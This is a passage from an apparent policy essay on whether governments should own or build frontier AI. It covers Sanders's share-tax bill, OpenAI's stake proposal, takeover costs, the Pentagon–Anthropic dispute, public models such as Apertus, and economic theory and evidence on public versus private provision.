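The cost would also be harder to share. Thousands of banks pay into the deposit insurance fund, while a levy on a handful of frontier developers might not cover the failure of one of them. A failed bank's shares are worth little, but an unsafe developer could be highly profitable, so its owners would demand compensation and fight the takeover in court.

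Governments could prepare for much of this without taking anything over. Large American banks already have to file plans for their own orderly failure. A law could require frontier developers to file similar plans and rehearse them, for example by finding and stopping every running agent within an hour while inspectors watch.

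## Government shares in AI companies and nationalization

A leading AI developer is expensive to acquire, unlike a failed bank. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, so a government that wanted to own it would have to buy the shares, collect them as a tax or accept them as a gift. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed collecting shares as a tax, OpenAI suggested something close to a gift of shares, and President Trump said he might take stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

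Public ownership can mean a share of the profits, votes in the company or full control. These would affect safety very differently, though people often discuss them as if they were the same. If the Treasury received a tenth of OpenAI's profits, the company would still keep nine-tenths of whatever it gained by skipping a safety test, and the government would have no new power to stop it.

A government could use its votes to influence a company if it had enough of them. An owner with 5 per cent can lose every contested vote, and shareholders rarely vote on matters such as how to isolate a test environment. A seat on the board gives more influence, because directors can ask for incident reports and a majority of them can replace the chief executive. A government can also hold a "golden share", which lets it veto certain decisions without owning much of the company. The United States has one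 in U.S. Steel, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. A golden share in OpenAI could work much like a licence by requiring the government's consent before each release or larger training run.

A government with full control of a developer could order safety work without proving a violation or imposing a fine. This would help if the developer gains from non-compliance, but not if it does not know how to contain its models, because a takeover would not give its engineers that knowledge.

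### Sanders's tax in shares

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would make large AI companies issue new shares to the Treasury until it held half of each, so a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. The new shares would have to match every existing class, so founders could not keep control through shares with extra votes. A company that issued too few shares would face a penalty based on a 60 per cent stake, which could give the government a majority.

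The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI models, data centres, chips or robotics. A company such as Google would have to split its AI business from the rest within 90 days. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, estimates that the shares would be worth $7 trillion. Paying out 5 per cent of the fund each year could then give every American more than $1,000 annually.

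An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the government's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. The President would nominate its seven members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and no more than four could belong to one party. Directors chosen by the commission could put worker welfare, public safety and its other goals ahead of profit without being sued for it. This is the strongest safety provision in the bill, because directors of an ordinary company have to consider what a delay will cost its shareholders.

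The commission would have less control than this suggests. With half of the votes, it could block a proposal that needs a majority but couldn't pass one alone. If the other shareholders opposed it, the commission could stop a merger but might not be able to make the company spend more on containing its agents. If the board were split evenly, either side could block the other's proposals.

The bill also forbids the commission to use its votes in any way that coordinates how rival companies compete. This rule makes sense for prices, since a common owner could otherwise turn the industry into a cartel. But it could prevent the commission from making every developer delay a dangerous kind of model at the same time. Sanders says Americans must be able to slow AI down, yet the commission might have to slow each company separately while its competitors carried on. Congress could fix this with an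 exception for safety measures that the commission published in advance.

BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists Sanders as the only sponsor and shows no action since the day he introduced the bill, when it went to the Senate Finance Committee. Like the other pending bills, the bill expires in January.

### OpenAI's offer and Trump's interest

OpenAI's suggestion is much smaller. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* cites a Financial Times report from early July that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of the company. Under the proposal, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI would have to give up similar stakes, possibly to something like Alaska's state fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend. The talks were at an early stage, and Congress would have to approve any deal.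 In July a source told Reuters that Anthropic had held no such talks, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

A 5 per cent stake would share some of the industry's wealth but give the government almost no influence over safety. It might also weaken oversight. Financial Express' *Trump asked Intel for 10% of the company* says Altman's plan was meant to ease tensions with an administration that had delayed some of the most advanced models. If so, OpenAI would be giving away shares partly in the hope of gentler regulation.

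The US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel is an uncomfortable precedent. In August 2025 Trump called on Intel's chief executive to resign, and days later he announced that the government would take about 10 per cent of the company. The government paid $8.9 billion and received no board seat. The money came from unspent grants under an earlier law on chip manufacturing, so Trump did not need a new appropriation, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* explains. No comparable money has been set aside for AI developers.

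*Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump answered "I might" when TIME magazine asked him in the autumn about stakes in the two companies. In the same interview, he firmly rejected nationalizing the leading AI companies, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. On 23 November he told CNBC that he would have "loved" to take a stake in Nvidia but worried about the legal issues. By the end of November, nobody had announced a government stake in either OpenAI or Anthropic.

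### What a takeover would cost

The table shows what shares in OpenAI would cost at the March valuation and at the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was reportedly seeking in September.

| Share of OpenAI | At $852 billion | At $1.4 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $42.6 billion | $70 billion |
| 50% | $426 billion | $700 billion |
| 100% | $852 billion | $1.4 trillion |

Buyers usually pay more than the market price for control, so the figures in the lower rows are probably too low. If the government borrowed $1.4 trillion at 4.5 per cent, it would pay $63 billion a year in interest, more than OpenAI's annual revenue as reported in August. That money would buy only one of the developers, and another, Anthropic, was worth $965 billion by June, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026).

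The government could not avoid this cost by seizing the company. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids it to take private property for public use without "just compensation". Courts normally set compensation at fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The President would also need authority from Congress. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War.

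Sanders tries to avoid compensation by calling his transfer a tax, since the government does not normally have to compensate people for taxes. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) says that companies or their shareholders may challenge the bill as unconstitutional. *The Era of Fuzzy Boundaries*, from the American Action Forum, a think tank that favours free markets, says the measure is most likely an illegal taking.

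The companies could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it made them hand over. The government could reply that the raisin programme was not a tax. But Congress has rarely, if ever, taxed a company by taking half its shares, so neither side could be confident of winning. If the government lost, keeping the shares would cost about $7 trillion by Sanders's estimate, roughly what the federal government spends in a year.

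Ordinary safety regulation avoids most of this cost. A law that requires OpenAI to isolate its tests may lower the value of its shares, but the government seldom has to compensate owners for that. The government would have to buy the whole business, including the parts that harm nobody, to control safety through a purchase.

### Whether a public owner would be more careful

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that the public should share the wealth AI creates because AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge. This argument supports giving the public a share of the profits, but it has little bearing on safety. Sanders's case on safety relies on a different claim, that a handful of billionaires should not decide the future of the technology alone.

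Charles Jennings, a former AI executive, called for nationalization in *There's Only One Way to Control AI* (2023), an essay in Politico. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would have to become closely involved in building superintelligence because start-ups could not protect it from foreign spies. He expected an arrangement closer to the Pentagon's relations with its contractors than to a literal seizure of the companies.

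The best argument for a takeover is that a government that owned two rival developers could tell both to wait until they had finished their safety tests. But that works only if the government controls every serious competitor. If it bought only OpenAI and slowed the company down, customers and researchers could move to Anthropic or Google. Even if it bought every American developer, it would not control Chinese ones.

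Ownership would also give the government information. A public director of OpenAI could have asked from the start about the incidents that the company later disclosed to California. Inspectors could get the same information without the government owning shares, if the law let them see internal records. Sanders's commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, so the public could see whether it had used them to demand better containment.

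Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told CBS News that a government with shares is a referee with "a personal stake in the teams". Suppose a stop order would reduce OpenAI's $1.4 trillion value by 2 per cent, or $28 billion. A government would lose $1.4 billion on paper if it owned 5 per cent of the company, and $14 billion if it owned half. That loss would give an official who mainly watched the public accounts a reason to leave the model running, though one who weighed all the costs to society would have counted the full $28 billion even if the government owned no shares.

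Trump watches the value of the government's shareholdings. He boasted in the summer that the Intel stake had grown to more than $60 billion. It had fallen to about $41 billion by October, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. A president who treats a share price as a measure of his own success will find it harder to order a company the government partly owns to stop selling its best product.

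Voters would also have a stake under Sanders's bill. If a safety order reduced the value of all the fund's shares by a tenth, each American's $1,000 payment would fall by about $100. People might accept that after a disaster, but a regulator usually wants to act before one, when people would be losing $100 to prevent harm that might never happen.

The fund's need for cash could push in the same direction. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, and the bill bars payments that would require the commission to sell its shares. If the money came from dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, because private shareholders own the other half. That is more than the nearly $600 billion that the Congressional Research Service expects AI investment in the United States to reach in 2026. The commission could make smaller payments, but that would disappoint the people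 to whom Sanders has promised the money. It would probably come under pressure to make the companies more profitable.

Fines would also lose some of their meaning. If the government owned half of OpenAI and fined it $1 billion, the government would bear half the fine through the reduced value of its own shares. Stop orders would still work, since they do not involve a payment.

A government could reduce the conflict by putting its shares in a separate fund with no votes and no contact with the regulator. That would suit a 5 per cent stake meant to share profits, but not Sanders's plan, since he wants votes in order to influence what the companies do. A golden share with no right to profits would suit his safety aim better, and would cost much less than a half stake in every company.

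Nationalization could also drive away staff. Much of an AI developer's value depends on a few hundred researchers, and the government cannot compel them to stay. If it bought OpenAI outright, it would pay many of its researchers large sums for their shares, which would remove a reason to keep working there. The government could offer new bonuses, but it would have to pay them far more than most public servants earn.

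Sanders's bill would leave the companies partly private but still make it harder to pay staff in shares. For every new share a company gave an engineer, it would have to issue another to the Treasury. Private shareholders would therefore bear the whole cost of the engineer's shares but receive only half the benefit of the engineer's work. The same rule would discourage new investment. If OpenAI sold $30 billion of new shares to investors at a fair price, the public fund would gain $15 billion at the expense of the earlier private owners. Companies would probably raise less money by selling shares, which would slow down careful developers as well as careless ones.

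Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which also favours free markets, has opposed nationalization and other plans to centralise control of AI, partly because he thinks the government power needed to enforce such control would itself be dangerous. How dangerous it would be depends partly on who holds it. Sanders would let the President remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but recent Supreme Court decisions have narrowed Congress's ability to protect officials in this way. A later president might be able to replace the whole commission and use its votes for purposes other than safety.

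### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government is not always more cautious than a company, though supporters of state control tend to assume it would be. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the government wanted to remove restrictions that the company wanted.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon later asked to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and he signed the formal decision on 3 March 2026. The designation lets the Pentagon stop its contractors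 from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

Hegseth relied on two laws for the designation, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was invalid under one of the laws, a defence procurement statute. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the judge also found it an unconstitutional attempt to punish Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

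On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets agencies exclude risky suppliers. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The majority pointed to an agency where Claude would not answer some researchers, and to Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. It held that a supplier can be a risk without meaning any harm. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

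The Pentagon has a serious case. Soldiers could die if a model refused a request during an operation, and an army cannot easily plan around a supplier that may object halfway through. Supporters of nationalization should also recognise the Pentagon's democratic argument that elected governments, not company executives, should decide how a country defends itself. Anthropic could stop selling to the Pentagon if it disliked the terms, and the Pentagon could buy from somebody else.

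But Hegseth's designation went beyond the Pentagon's own purchases, because it also affects contractors that were content with Anthropic's terms. On 20 October, seventeen former national security officials who had served under presidents of both parties asked the court to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* summarises their argument that Hegseth announced the result four days before his formal decision and supplied the reasons afterwards. The officials also warned that companies would stop building safeguards if the Pentagon could designate them over any safeguard it disliked.

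On 15 October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing before the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Unless the court rehears the case or the Supreme Court intervenes, the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic will stand, despite the company's victory in California.

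The dispute is imperfect evidence about public ownership. The Pentagon was a customer that wanted a weapon or an intelligence tool that would follow instructions. A commission with a legal duty to protect public safety might well have sided with Anthropic. The dispute was also about how the military would use Claude, not whether Anthropic could contain its agents during tests. On that kind of danger, the same administration was at times stricter than Anthropic, as when the Commerce Department took two of the company's models off the market in June.

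Still, a government that wanted fewer restrictions as a customer seems unlikely to want more as an owner. Anthropic could refuse Hegseth and then take him to court because it was a separate company with its own directors and lawyers. If the government had owned it, Hegseth would have needed only the agreement of the officials running the company to remove both restrictions, and there might have been no lawsuit.

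## AI built by governments

A government that does not want to buy an AI developer can build AI itself. In principle, this solves the problem of private developers missing safety standards, because the state can apply the standards to its own work. Governments have tried or proposed building a public model, providing public computing for researchers, and sharing a laboratory with other countries. None of these efforts has yet produced a model close to the best private ones, and safety is rarely their main aim.

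### Switzerland's public model

In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a pair of language models that anyone can download. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists a core team of 17 people. The models have 70 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The team trained them on 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) in 1,811 languages.

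The main training run of the larger model took about 6 million hours of AI chip time. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, that comes to $18 million. The team estimates that a well-prepared repeat would take 90 days on 4,096 chips, including interruptions. That is nearly 9 million chip hours, or about $27 million at the same price. Neither cost includes salaries or earlier experiments.

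The Swiss team published scripts that let others rebuild its training data, whereas some private developers had not published even the required summary of theirs when the European Commission wrote to them in August 2026. The team also left out text from websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect it, including text copied before the owners objected. Because a publicly funded team followed such rules, it is harder for a company to argue that they are unworkable.

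The model is much weaker than its private competitors. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the larger version scored 69.6 per cent, while Meta's Llama 3.3, a model of the same size, scored 87.5 per cent. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the scores were 30.8 and 60.3 per cent. Llama 3.3 was nine months old by then and well behind the best models on sale. Apertus did better with languages. Before its final training as a chatbot, it had the highest score of any model in the comparison on a multilingual test of common sense.

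Public ownership did not make Apertus noticeably safer either. On a test of harmful answers in 12 languages, where lower is better, the larger model scored between 38 and 58 per cent, depending on the language and the kind of harm. Hernández-Cano and colleagues cite averages of 21 to 45 per cent for other downloadable models, although the scores are not strictly comparable. The team also tried to elicit dangerous answers by hand and found nothing it thought justified delaying the release.

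That was probably the right decision for such a weak model. But nobody can withdraw the copies of Apertus that people have already downloaded. A public laboratory that built a model able to hack as well as Claude Mythos 5 would have to give up the openness that is the main attraction of Apertus.

### The Genesis Mission

The United States has concentrated on giving its scientists computing power, data and AI tools through the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and the Department of Energy leads. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes commitments from more than 15 federal agencies and a first group of 278 research projects. The programme's aims include finding the causes of chronic disease, making the electricity grid cheaper to run and designing new materials.

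According to FedScoop, the US Department of Energy committed $320 million in December 2025 to a shared computing platform, AI models and related projects, and later offered another $293 million to research teams. The Institute for Progress' *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* explains that most of this money comes from the department's ordinary budget. Meanwhile, the President asked Congress to cut the department's Office of Science by 13 per cent in 2027, to $7.1 billion. Other governments are also contributing, including Japan through a $1 billion partnership, according to GovCon Wire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*. The computing platform, called the American Science Cloud, has since opened to its first users, according to GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research*.

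None of the challenges on the White House's list is about keeping AI under control. One would use AI agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of nuclear weapon components, so a government that builds AI will not necessarily choose the most cautious uses for it. The government also still relies on private developers under the programme, as the Department of Energy's AI budget includes buying commercial AI tools.

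Private spending is far larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the whole $5 billion Genesis commitment in two and a half days, and the estimated $18 million for training Apertus in 13 minutes. This overstates the gap somewhat, because the companies' data centres also store photographs and run other firms' software. But a government would struggle to close the gap even if it treated AI as a matter of defence. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* lists $32.8 billion for the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons, less than a fifth of the average planned investment per company.

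### A "CERN for AI"

Smaller countries could pool their money, as 12 European states did in the 1950s to found CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, has promised to do something similar for AI. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* reports that she announced €200 billion of investment at a summit in Paris in February 2025, although most of that was to come from private companies.

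The most detailed plan comes from a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. Its *CERN for AI* argues that Europe cannot rely on foreign companies, or on regulation alone, to make AI trustworthy, and that the investment is too large for anyone in Europe to make alone. The centre's *Building CERN for AI* would give member countries ultimate control of the laboratory. Two independent boards of experts would check whether it was keeping to its mission and how it expanded and released its work. Britain, Switzerland and Canada could join from the start, and other countries could later join at a lower tier of membership, without access to the most sensitive technology.

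The plan would use an EU legal form called a joint undertaking, which is quicker to set up than a treaty organisation. But Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that CERN succeeded because a binding treaty committed its members to real collaboration, and that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of that. A treaty would also make it hard for one impatient government to change the rules, which would help a laboratory that might have to delay a profitable model.

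A separate project, the European Frontier AI initiative, would be a non-profit laboratory, though one of its aims is to create private companies. Bertuzzi reported in January 2026 that France, Germany and the Commission were behind it and planned to launch it in late March (*Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*, 2026). In February the project had still not settled its funding, location or leadership (Bertuzzi, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, 2026).

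Other European money goes directly to private developers. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced a competition to fund one frontier model. A consortium led by the Italian company Domyn won with a plan for an open model of more than 400 billion parameters, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*. Germany's innovation agency SPRIND offers new laboratories up to €25 million per team and would help up to three of them raise as much as €1 billion each, according to its *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?* These programmes may give Europe its own suppliers, but they create more private developers for the AI Office to supervise.

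### When the state should do the work itself

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) presents an economic theory of when a government should provide a service itself instead of paying a company to do it. The theory starts from the fact that no contract can specify everything. A prison contract can set the number of guards, for instance, but it cannot describe every situation in which a guard may use force. The owner of the prison decides whatever the contract leaves open.

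In their model, a manager can put effort into cutting costs or into improving quality. Effort e on costs saves c(e) but damages quality by d(e), while effort i on quality adds a net benefit of q(i). Society does best when the manager chooses e and i to maximise

c(e) − d(e) + q(i) − e − i.

A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone, and the contract does not make the owner pay for the damage. But the government is the only customer, so the owner has to negotiate with it to be paid for an improvement, and gets half of the benefit. The private owner therefore maximises

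c(e) + ½q(i) − e − i.

A public manager needs the government's permission for either kind of change, and the government counts the damage to quality. It can also replace the manager and keep part of the value of the manager's ideas. If λ is the share of that value that depends on the manager, the two sides bargain over that share and split it equally. The public manager maximises

½λ × [c(e) − d(e) + q(i)] − e − i.

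The private owner cuts costs too much. The public manager does too little of everything, but lowers quality to save money only when the saving is larger than the damage.

Suppose a shortcut in monitoring AI tests takes $10 million of effort to devise, saves $50 million and adds $45 million of expected harm that no rule forbids. A private developer takes the shortcut and gains $40 million, while society loses $5 million. A public manager would get at most half of the $5 million saving net of harm, which is less than the $10 million of effort, and so doesn't devise it. Now suppose a better monitoring method also takes $10 million of effort and is worth $30 million to society. A private developer paid half of that gains $5 million and develops it. If λ is one half, a public manager would get only $7.5 million and doesn't develop it. Counting both innovations, private provision is better by $15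 million. If the shortcut instead adds $500 million of expected harm, public provision is better by $440 million.

Hart and colleagues conclude that the state should provide a service itself when cutting costs badly damages aspects of quality that a contract cannot specify, and when innovation matters little or public employees have good reasons to innovate. They think prisons meet these conditions, but would leave rubbish collection to private firms.

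Their argument applies to safety standards as well as contracts, because they treat any regulation of a private company as an incomplete contract. SB 53 is incomplete in this way because it sets no minimum standard for containing agents. A developer can save money by watching its tests less closely, and other people bear most of the harm if an agent escapes. Competition does not correct this, since customers cannot see how a developer runs its internal tests. The case for public provision is weaker where a regulator can check the result, for example by trying to break into a developer's servers.

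The theory fits frontier AI less well on innovation. Nobody knows how to contain the most capable agents reliably, so the world needs new safety methods at least as much as it needs developers to stop taking shortcuts. Hart and colleagues favour private weapons makers for a similar reason, since armies need better weapons and can test whether they work. But Hart and colleagues want the armed forces themselves to stay public, because the owner of a private army could threaten the state. That concern may eventually apply to very capable AI systems, which could resemble an army more than a weapon.

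In the model, public employees have less reason than private ones to improve quality, but AI researchers could be an exception. They are so hard to replace that λ might be close to one, which would make the difference small. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* instead traces weak incentives in the public sector to managers' lack of control, together with softer limits on their budgets. If that is right, a government could hire irreplaceable researchers and still get too little from them.

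The more serious gap is that the model has only one customer, the government, which chooses who provides the service. That is true of prisons, but a government that opens an AI laboratory leaves OpenAI and Anthropic in business, with the same reasons to cut corners as before. Public provision protects people from a private developer's shortcuts only if it replaces that developer's work.

### Whether public bodies obey the rules

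The model also assumes that the government acts in the public interest, and Hart and colleagues discuss how corruption and patronage change their conclusions. Pollution records give some idea of how public bodies behave in practice. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares public and private organisations that do the same work under the same American laws. It uses records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals, and from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people. The estimates adjust for size, past violations, local incomes and other factors.

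| Outcome | Public compared with private | Clear of chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation of air pollution law in a year | 1 percentage point more likely (9% above the average rate) | Yes |
| Serious violation of air pollution law in a year | 1 percentage point more likely (20% above the average rate) | Yes |
| Health violations per water utility per year | 0.02 more (14%) | Yes |
| Monitoring and reporting violations per water utility per year | 0.18 more (29%) | Yes |
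| Fine after an air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The largest difference in water violations was in monitoring and reporting, which depends mostly on management. Health violations can also result from factors outside managers' control, such as a polluted river.

Konisky and Teodoro explain the pattern with Becker's comparison between the cost of obeying and the expected penalty. Obeying is harder for a public manager, who has to persuade politicians to raise water bills or taxes, while a private company can pass the cost on more easily. The expected penalty is also lower, because a fine on a public utility takes money from the people the regulator is meant to protect, and the regulator cannot credibly threaten to close the only water supplier in town. Public bodies also have powerful political allies. The Tennessee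 Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost repeatedly in court over environmental objections to its Tellico Dam, and then got Congress to exempt the dam.

The differences are modest. One percentage point means one more violator a year among 100 power plants or hospitals. Across all large sources of air pollution, public ones still violated the law more often, but the difference could have been due to chance. The records also don't show managers' motives, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. Konisky warned against treating the results as a simple case for privatisation and suggested giving public agencies stronger incentives and more help, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

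Private AI developers may be worse at obeying safety rules than private utilities. A water company can recover the cost of a new filter from its customers, but an AI developer that loses its lead over competitors by spending two extra months on tests cannot recover that loss from anyone. A public laboratory that did not depend on sales would be under less pressure to cut its tests short.

The penalties in AI laws would hardly affect a public laboratory. Under the EU's AI Act, a national laboratory with no turnover would face a maximum fine of €15 million, which one public body would pay to another. The Kill Switch Act and most of SB 53's duties have revenue tests, so they would not cover a public laboratory that gave its models away, however dangerous those models were.

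### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States once had one government agency both develop and regulate nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Commission ran the country's nuclear weapons programme from 1946, and in 1954 Congress told it both to promote civilian nuclear power and to license the power stations. By the early 1970s critics, including some of the government's own experts, accused it of playing down doubts about whether emergency cooling systems would work in an accident. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 because its role in promoting nuclear power conflicted with its role in regulating it. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, and a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and weapons.

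The split did not solve the problem for the government's own sites. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees private power stations, but the Department of Energy still largely supervises the safety of its own nuclear facilities. Konisky and Teodoro note that the government still faces an immense clean-up of pollution from its past activities.

Congress could now repeat the mistake with AI. The Department of Energy leads the Genesis Mission, and the bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would also put it in charge of compulsory tests for frontier models. The department has the right experts, but it would examine companies whose tools it uses and whose progress it wants to speed up. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that a state cannot credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority without firm barriers between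 those roles. A state that builds its own models needs such barriers even more, because it would judge its own work.

### Whether a public developer would slow the race

Supporters of public AI hope that a laboratory without shareholders could wait to release its models until they were safe. It may be able to, but its effect on other developers depends on whether it replaces an existing competitor or becomes an additional one.

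Suppose a developer loses $100 million if a rival releases a comparable model while it is still running safety tests, and each rival has a 20 per cent chance of doing so. With three rivals, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent, so testing costs the developer $49 million on average. If a government adds a fourth rival that behaves like the others, the cost rises to $59 million. If the government instead turns one of the three into a public laboratory that never releases first, the cost falls to $36 million.

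The existing government programmes look like another competitor in the AI race. In the White House's announcement of the Genesis commitments, the US interior secretary spoke of winning "the global race for AI". SPRIND, Germany's innovation agency, wants Europe to be a counterweight to the United States and China. A race between states could be harder to stop than a race between companies, because governments can keep their work secret and no regulator has authority over them. A joint laboratory would reduce rivalry among its members, but the European plans include neither the United States nor China.

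A public laboratory could also slow the race by speeding up safety work, and it would not need the world's best model to do so. If it published a method that halved testing time, each rival's chance of getting ahead would fall to roughly 10 per cent. With three rivals, testing would then cost the developer about $27 million, less than if the government had taken over one of the rivals.

### What a public developer would need

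Computing power is the first limit on the AI governments can build. Switzerland's Apertus took about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a fifteenth of the 10²⁶ at which SB 53 begins to apply. At the same speed per chip, Switzerland would have to run all 10,752 chips of its national supercomputer for about 17 months to reach that threshold. Private developers would have released several new models by then.

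Hiring staff is also a problem. The Swiss core team shows that a small group can train a respectable model, and Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a public body can hire technical experts. But a public laboratory that tried to match the frontier would compete for researchers with companies that pay them in shares worth millions. It would have a better chance of hiring people who want to publish their work or who left a company because of its safety practices.

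A public developer also needs a regulator that belongs to a different ministry and can do more than fine it. Since the laboratory would run on public computers, the regulator could have the right to cut off its access until it fixed a fault. Whether the law covers the laboratory should depend on how powerful its models are, not on its revenue. The laboratory's budget should include money for safety work from the start, so that its managers do not have to ask politicians for more each time a rule changes.

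All of this is easier if the laboratory's purpose does not require the most powerful model. It could develop ways to contain agents and detect their escapes, and test these methods on models that anyone can download. Those models are not far behind the best closed models at hacking. Some dangers will appear first in unreleased private models, so the laboratory would still need access to those.

A government could also keep a reliable, less capable model ready for hospitals and public offices. This would help it avoid the problem the FAA faced with Boeing, which it could not close because airlines could not get the planes they needed elsewhere. If essential services could switch to a public model within a day, the government could order a private developer to stop operating without cutting off those services' access to AI.
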